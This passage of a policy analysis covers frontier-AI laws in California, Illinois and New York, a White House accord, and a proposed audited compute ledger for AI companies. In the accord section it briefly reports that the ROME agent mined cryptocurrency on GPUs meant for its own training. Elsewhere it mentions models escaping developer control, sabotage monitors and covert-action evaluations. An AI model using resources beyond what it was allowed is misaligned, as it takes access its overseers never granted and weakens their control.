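The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first state law on the most advanced models. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, discarded branches or teacher models.

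The threshold is ten times the EU's and about five times the compute used in the worked example. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model and intends to use that much compute, so its internal allocation is evidence under this law too.

The company has to work out the total to know whether the law applies, but it doesn't have to send the figure to anyone. For each new frontier model, it must publish a report with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large frontier developer, one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must add summaries of its risk assessments. The report doesn't have to include training compute. The Legislature recognized that outsiders might struggle to verify which companies are covered. It told California's Department of Technology to consider this problem when making the changes to the definitions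 that it must recommend every year from 2027.

### When a false compute figure breaks SB 53

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law lists the kinds of incident that count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

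Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they manage these risks, and may not make false statements about whether they follow it. Both bans exempt statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators' changes to the bill included this exemption and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

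The team leader's false report of 14.4 million GPU-hours almost certainly falls outside the law. The ban applies to statements by the developer, and this was an employee's statement to the developer about a budget. If the company published the figure as the compute used to train the model, the statement would be its own, but it still wouldn't concern catastrophic risk. Investors might have a claim over it, but California's attorney general would need a different law to bring a case.

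The answer changes if the false figure describes safety work. Suppose the company publishes that it spent 4.8 million GPU-hours testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, when the team had used those hours for pre-training. A court could well find that statement material, because it is about managing catastrophic risk. But if the people who wrote it had reasonably relied on the team's false records, the exemption would probably protect the company. This defence is weaker if someone had warned the company that its labels were unreliable, because relying on them would no longer be clearly reasonable.

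A false compute total can also lead to a violation that doesn't depend on anyone's statement. Suppose a company promises in its framework to repeat its tests for dangerous abilities whenever the compute used on a model has doubled, and a false total causes it to miss a test. Failing to follow its own framework is a separate violation, and the good-faith exemption doesn't apply because it covers only statements. As under the EU's rules, mislabelled compute could also hide that a model is over the threshold, in which case the violation would be failing to report it.

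The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum is about a tenth of what the overrun in the worked example cost. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that made a false statement would apparently break the law without facing a fine under it.

### Who can safely report a bad figure

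SB 53 gives special protections to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model causing injury after its developer loses control of it. The people most likely to spot a false compute figure run the scheduler or pay the invoices, and few of them would fit that definition.

A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to retaliation by the company, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without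 the report.

Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report isn't shared this way with any officer or director accused in it. If the two OpenAI employees were covered by the law and their concerns met the legal test, a report through such a channel should have reached the board. People other than the executives responsible for the deadline would then have known about the concerns, though the law wouldn't have forced OpenAI to delay its tests.

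Other staff keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a violation of the law. An accountant who thinks a false compute figure has misled investors could probably rely on it, but an engineer who finds that a team has exceeded its allocation probably couldn't, because a company's internal budget isn't law.

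### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act includes confidential reporting channels and protection for employees who raise AI safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

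The Illinois Act adds a requirement that developers with more than $500 million in revenue hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. This duty starts on 1 January 2028, and the maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Again, only the state's attorney general can enforce them.

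This audit covers compliance with a safety law, so compute records matter only in places. An auditor might need a training total to decide whether a model counts as a frontier model, or to check a promise about testing in the company's framework. A careful auditor would compare that total with the scheduler's log, but one who accepted the company's own list of frontier models might never open the log. Neither would have much reason to ask whether the video team got its promised chips. A company that wrongly believes all its models are below the threshold won't hire an auditor at all.

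### New York's version and the bill in Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the Illinois law. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, gives the Act's threshold as more than 10²⁶ operations. The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A false compute figure would therefore be judged much as it would be in California.

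An amendment in 2026 made compute less important to the RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the original version used compute to decide which developers were large enough for the stricter duties, and that legislators replaced this test with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is easier to verify because finance departments already have to report it accurately for tax and to investors. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. But New York gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules under the Act, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Of the three states, New York may therefore be the most likely to ask for compute figures without passing another law.

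Congress could still change this. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The original version would have barred states from imposing new duties on these developers in areas that include outside audits. On 19 November, one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stricter state laws remain in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. She hadn't released the full text by the end of the month.

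The rewritten bill would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. An auditor could hardly judge how much of that work a company does without knowing how much compute its AI agents use. The bill might therefore bring auditors closer to examining R&D compute than any of the state laws do, but that depends on wording that nobody outside Congress has seen.

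### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an outside auditor or evaluator. Reports from all three are to go to an independent committee of the company's board.

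That last arrangement addresses a weakness in the reporting chain for compute figures, because auditors would speak to the committee without going through executives. But the controls concern what models do. The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), requires each company to stop its models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. Such a committee would probably deal with the ROME agent, which mined cryptocurrency on GPUs meant for its own training, but not with a manager who moved the same GPUs from safety testing to a late product, unless the move left the monitoring short of compute.

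The accord doesn't set up a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company has a lot of freedom over what its auditor examines. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that California enacted laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors, which may make the auditors easier to judge.

The accord originally had no deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists those that officials and the companies agreed to on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have the board committee meet. The published milestones don't mention compute budgets, and the accord has no penalty for missing a milestone.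 Falsely claiming to have met one could still be risky, because SB 53 covers statements about managing catastrophic risk even if the promise behind them was voluntary.

### Which duties reach the records

| Duty | Does it reach compute records? |
|---|---|
| EU notification and technical documentation | Directly, for a model's training total |
| Company accounts and prospectuses | Directly, for total spending |
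| The 10²⁶ thresholds in the three state laws | Directly, but the company only has to calculate the figure |
| False-statement bans in California and New York | Indirectly, if the figure supports a claim about catastrophic risk or its management |
| California's duty to follow a published framework | Indirectly, if the framework depends on compute |
| Illinois's audits from 2028 | Indirectly, where compliance depends on compute |
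| The White House accord | Indirectly at most, through the monitoring of models |
| A team's allocation, or an overrun or diversion with no link to these duties | Not reached |

Diverting compute from safety testing can fall in the last row of the table or higher up, depending on what the company has put in writing. A large developer in California has to deliver any specific amount of compute that its framework promises for testing. If the framework promises only "adequate" testing, the same diversion may break no law. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to leave the amount out of its framework.

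## A proposed company-wide compute ledger with outside audit

The laws and agreements described so far let an AI company divide its chips as it likes and keep the split private. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their chips, publish how much compute goes to research, customers and other uses, and let an outside auditor check the figures. Dean and Larsen both work for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop.

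Dean and Larsen want the ledger mainly to verify a slowdown. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Leicht complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that no one knows what pacing means or how it would work. Dean and Larsen's answer is to limit the share of compute that a company spends on making its models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the version on their group's blog, they roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term for a period in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors and progress speeds up sharply. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent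 disaster, and they would use it to set up stricter rules.

Such a ledger could help to check a claim by Anthropic. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for part of the delay, but outsiders can't tell how much. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that if companies delay only the training runs, better methods pile up unused and the next run may produce a sudden jump. With a ledger, readers could at least see whether capabilities research took a smaller share of Anthropic's compute in December than in October.

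### From job log to published split

The first of the proposal's four steps is a log. Each entry would list a job's chip type, time window, GPU-hours and the person or account responsible. For a research job, it would also identify the code and datasets, any jobs or AI agents that the job started, and any agent that started it. An auditor who found an odd experiment could then trace it back through the agents to a person. When a model answers customers, the log would record the account, the number of tokens and whether the company later trains on the exchange. It would include a transcript unless the company had agreed not to keep the customer's data.

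In the second step, the company would convert all the hours to one unit, such as an hour on an H100, and classify the jobs. If a newer chip does the work of two and a half H100s, 1,000 hours on it would count as 2,500 H100 hours. The ratio is debatable because a chip can be 2.5 times as fast at training but only twice as fast at answering customers, so Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish the ratios they use. AI systems and people would classify the jobs together. The company would also estimate its idle compute, which includes spare chips, chips under repair and new chips not yet in use.

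The third step is to publish the split, for example every two weeks. Each report would explain the method, give an estimated error rate and list any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as having little effect on capabilities. In the fourth step, a third party verifies the report.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented disclosures, one from a company working at full speed and one from a company that has slowed down.

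| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the exchanges feed into training | 2% | 1% (implied) |
| Serving customers, otherwise | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They count the exchanges that feed into training as capabilities work, which makes 66% in the first case and 20% in the second. The 66% happens to be close to the two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending that Tom's Hardware attributed to training, research and internal use.

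Readers would need the company's total compute as well as the percentage split, because percentages alone could mislead them, much as they did with OpenAI's safety pledge. If the total grew 3.3-fold between the two disclosures, 20% of it would supply as many chip-hours for capabilities work as 66% did before. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year.

The idea of standard compute accounting dates back to at least 2020. That year Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors recommended in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that at least one AI lab measure the computing power behind a single project in great detail and report whether others could adopt the method. They argued that the lack of a common standard made voluntary reports less useful and claims about compute harder to verify. Casper and colleagues later proposed their seven principles for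 such standards, partly to make the standards harder to game. Dean and Larsen's ledger covers the whole company, so a job left out of one model's account still has to appear elsewhere in it.

### Where safety work ends and capabilities work begins

Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it does anything to make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. That covers most experiments on algorithms and data, generating training data, training better models, and using AI agents for any of these. They admit they can't define the category precisely and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't get large gains in capability from compute that isn't counted as capabilities work.

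Suppose a team trains a small model to find faults in code that a larger model writes. The small model is a safety monitor if the company uses it to catch sabotage, but a training tool if the company uses its verdicts to reward the larger model for better code. The code, data and chips can be identical in both cases, and managers may think of the second use months after the job has finished. An honest engineer who has to label the job at launch might therefore not know which label is right.

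Purpose is the hardest entry in the ledger to check. A chip was either on or off, and a customer's payment leaves a record with both parties, but the purpose of an experiment depends on what people plan to do with the result. One invented log entry in the proposal is for a research job of 96,000 GPU-hours with a named owner, a dataset and a script called "train.py". An auditor would learn a good deal from that entry about what ran, but the script's name wouldn't show the job's purpose, because nearly any training script could have that name.

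The broad definition makes it harder to pass off capabilities work as safety research, but it could hurt real safety research. Under a 15% cap, any safety project that also improved the model would compete with the main training run for the same 15%. OpenAI's Superalignment team did badly in this kind of competition even without a cap. Managers would also have a reason to prefer safety research that couldn't improve a product, which might exclude some of the most useful work.

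In August the AI Futures Project had suggested a way to avoid the classification. Companies would spend a minimum share of their compute, such as 25%, on safety research and publish the code and results, with a few approved exceptions. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. However, researchers might keep the company's best code out of their experiments to avoid leaking it, which would make the results less relevant to the models that matter. Because the group was unsure about this, it suggested starting at around 5%.

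### Five million missing chip-hours

Suppose a company has 100 million chip-hours available over two weeks, the equivalent of about 298,000 chips running day and night. Its workload logs account for 88 million, and another 7 million were idle:

$$100 - 88 - 7 = 5 \text{ million chip-hours missing}$$

An auditor should first check how the company measured the 7 million idle hours. Subtracting the logged hours from the available hours would have given 12 million, and no hours would have appeared to be missing. With that method, the accounts would balance in every report, whatever the chips were running. The idle figure therefore has to come from separate evidence, such as the chips' power use.

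Several ordinary mistakes could produce a gap of this size, and so could something worse.

| Possible explanation | How it could arise | What the auditor would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | The company counted 30,000 new chips from the first day but switched them on a week later | Delivery and power records |
| Inconsistent conversion | Newer chips supply half the capacity; the capacity list counts each as 2 H100s, the job log as 1.8 | The ratios behind both figures |
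| Crashed jobs | Jobs failed before the log had recorded their hours | Error reports from the machines |
| Unlogged work | Someone ran jobs that the log doesn't cover | Power and network records; interviews with staff |

The auditor can't dismiss the gap just because the company offers a plausible explanation. If 5 million hours were unaccounted for in each of four consecutive reports, the total would be 20 million, more than the 19.2 million GPU-hours of the training run in the earlier worked example. Mistakes can also cancel out. If the company had left 5 million chip-hours off its capacity list, the same amount of unlogged work would have produced no gap.

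Now suppose the auditor traces all 5 million to jobs that crashed. The ledger then balances, with 93 million hours of work and 7 million idle. If the company divides its compute as in Dean and Larsen's full-speed example, 64 million hours went to capabilities R&D and 4 million to non-capabilities R&D. If someone relabels 3 million hours of training as safety research, those entries become 61 million and 7 million, and the total is still 100 million. The total still matches the chip count, the electricity bill and the suppliers' invoices, because the false label doesn't change how much computing was done. The total would also balance if some of the logged jobs did nothing, like the ones Ai2's researchers used to leave running on their GPUs.

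The 30 published project descriptions are meant for this problem. The auditor would pick projects at random in proportion to their compute, so in this case each pick would have a three-in-seven chance of landing on relabelled work, and a sample of 30 would almost certainly include some. Even if only a tenth of the category were false, the chance of picking at least one false project would be

$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%.$$

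Auditors would find it hard to tell whether a job labelled as safety work really is, because the company writes the descriptions. A training job with a well-written safety description may look fine to anyone who doesn't compare it with the code. How the results are used would be better evidence. If the model from a "safety" job is used in a product six months later, the label was probably wrong or has at least become wrong.

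### What chip suppliers can confirm

According to Lifland, the auditor must check that the compute they can see was used as the company claims and that the company has no other compute. The reconciliation is poor at detecting hidden compute because the company itself supplies the figure of 100 million.

Cloud providers can independently supply part of the company's chip-hour total from their records of the chips it rented. Suppose the company's ledger lists 60 million rented chip-hours and 40 million on its own machines. If the providers' invoices add up to 63 million, 3 million rented chip-hours are missing from the ledger, and the auditor can ask who ordered them.

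Providers can usually confirm only the amount of compute, and most customers would object if a provider tried to find out what each job was for. Some providers aren't very independent either. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic while training a rival model, and Google supplies its own researchers with TPUs, so both the supplier's and the customer's records of that work belong to Google. For chips that a company owns, an auditor would have to rely on purchase, delivery and electricity records. Invoices also help only if the auditor knows which providers to ask.

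Governments have begun to ask providers who is using their chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to a data centre that gives such companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. A data centre that won't answer questions about its customers counts as a potential violator. An auditor looking for undeclared rented chips would need the same kind of customer record, though the rule is an export control and doesn't test any AI company's figures.

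### How much error would remain

Dean and Larsen don't believe their basic version could verify a slowdown. A company that had promised to slow down would gain a great deal by secretly breaking the promise, and they argue that the method isn't robust enough when the incentive to cheat is that strong. Executives might lie to the auditor, or staff might hide work from their leaders, who would then publish a false figure in good faith.

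Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about work on outside compute that never enters the ledger and capabilities work under the wrong label, because neither requires a deliberate lie. Teams whose managers watch a percentage will tend to find reasons to put their own projects in the favoured category. Dean and Larsen would have each report state explicitly that the company isn't doing either of these things. This disclosure would start as part of the company's safety framework under SB 53 and later move to financial filings or another channel with stronger penalties. They expect it to prompt a lot of checking inside the company, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they weren't signing something false. That seems right, and this checking might catch a team leader who misreports an overrun even if the auditor never would.

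Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. Nobody has built this system, so no record of past audits supports the forecast, and the true error could be several times larger or smaller. Compute auditors do not yet have financial auditors' long experience of how their methods fail. A company could test the figure by having a separate team plant false labels and unlogged jobs, then counting how many the auditor found.

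The size of the possible error also depends heavily on what the 6% is a percentage of. If it means 6% of the reported figure, a company that reports capabilities work at the 15% cap might really be using 15.9%, a negligible difference. If it means six percentage points of the company's total compute, the true share could be 21%, which is 40% above the cap. The same six points would matter much less if the company reported 66%. An audit with a fixed error of this kind is least useful when the cap is strict, which is also when the company has the most to gain from cheating.

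On the second reading, the error at the company in the reconciliation would be 6 million chip-hours every two weeks. That is more than both the missing 5 million and the 4.8 million by which the team in the worked example overran. An audit could therefore be accurate enough to verify a slowdown and still miss a large overrun by one team. The underlying log would be much better evidence of the overrun, but only for someone who looked up that team.

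### Cost, secrecy and security

Most of the raw data for the ledger probably exists already in schedulers, billing systems and invoices. The main expense would be classifying the research jobs and checking the labels every two weeks. For comparison, Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes a smaller exercise in which Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether its models could covertly work against their developers. That is two person-years on a fairly narrow set of claims. An audit of everything that runs on several hundred thousand chips would presumably need far more people, or a great deal of trust in AI classifiers.

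Companies would also worry about secrecy. A rival who saw the capabilities share jump from 50% to 65% might guess that a large training run had begun, and descriptions of 30 research projects could reveal more. Lifland thinks publication is desirable but less essential than the audit, so a company could show the details only to the auditor or a regulator. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a technical safeguard, an isolated environment that would examine workloads and release only a disclosure in a format both sides had agreed on beforehand.

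David (in Somerville) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that such tools aren't ready to use, though he stresses that he isn't an expert. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) was more optimistic and listed the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders could verify already or in the near future. The two accounts can be reconciled because the UN brief includes audits by people, which need some access and trust, whereas David is writing about treaties between countries that expect each other to cheat.

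AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that even rival countries could monitor each other's AI companies without new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the companies, with read-only access to their messages, code and compute records. This would be a much stronger check on what compute is used for, because a team that calls its training run a safety test will probably discuss it more frankly in internal messages. It would also give a foreign government's inspectors a close view of the company's most valuable secrets.

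The security objection is that a thief could use a complete ledger to learn which datasets, scripts and models matter most and where they run. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated clusters to make them harder to steal. Every auditor with access to those clusters would slightly weaken the isolation. Auditors could reduce the risk by working on the company's premises and taking away only totals, but they would then depend on the company's own systems to show them everything.

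### Replies from companies and auditors

No AI company or audit firm seems to have replied publicly to the proposal by early December 2026. It was then less than three weeks old, and Larsen and Dean had published it quickly and said they weren't very confident in any given detail, so the lack of replies means little.

Some people at the companies had supported outside checks in general. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 468* in August that slowing AI development would require ways to verify both what companies report and what they do, and compared this to nuclear arms control. Amodei's November essay called for laws requiring audits and giving independent experts the same access as employees, according to UA.News. Supporting audits in general is much easier than agreeing to publish a compute split every two weeks.

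On 16 November, the day before the proposal came out, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can access source code, training data and monitoring systems as their work requires, but they are starting with alignment and safeguards, not with how OpenAI divides its compute. Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo's terms could be a useful model for a compute audit. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

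Zvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has also proposed a different measure for pacing, the perplexity of pre-trained models. OpenAI published figures on how its own models' perplexity had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 is like having to choose between ten equally likely tokens. Nobody would have to decide whether a job was safety research, because perplexity tracks how good the models have become, not how the chips were used. For the same reason, it could improve on schedule while a safety team received none of the compute it had been promised.
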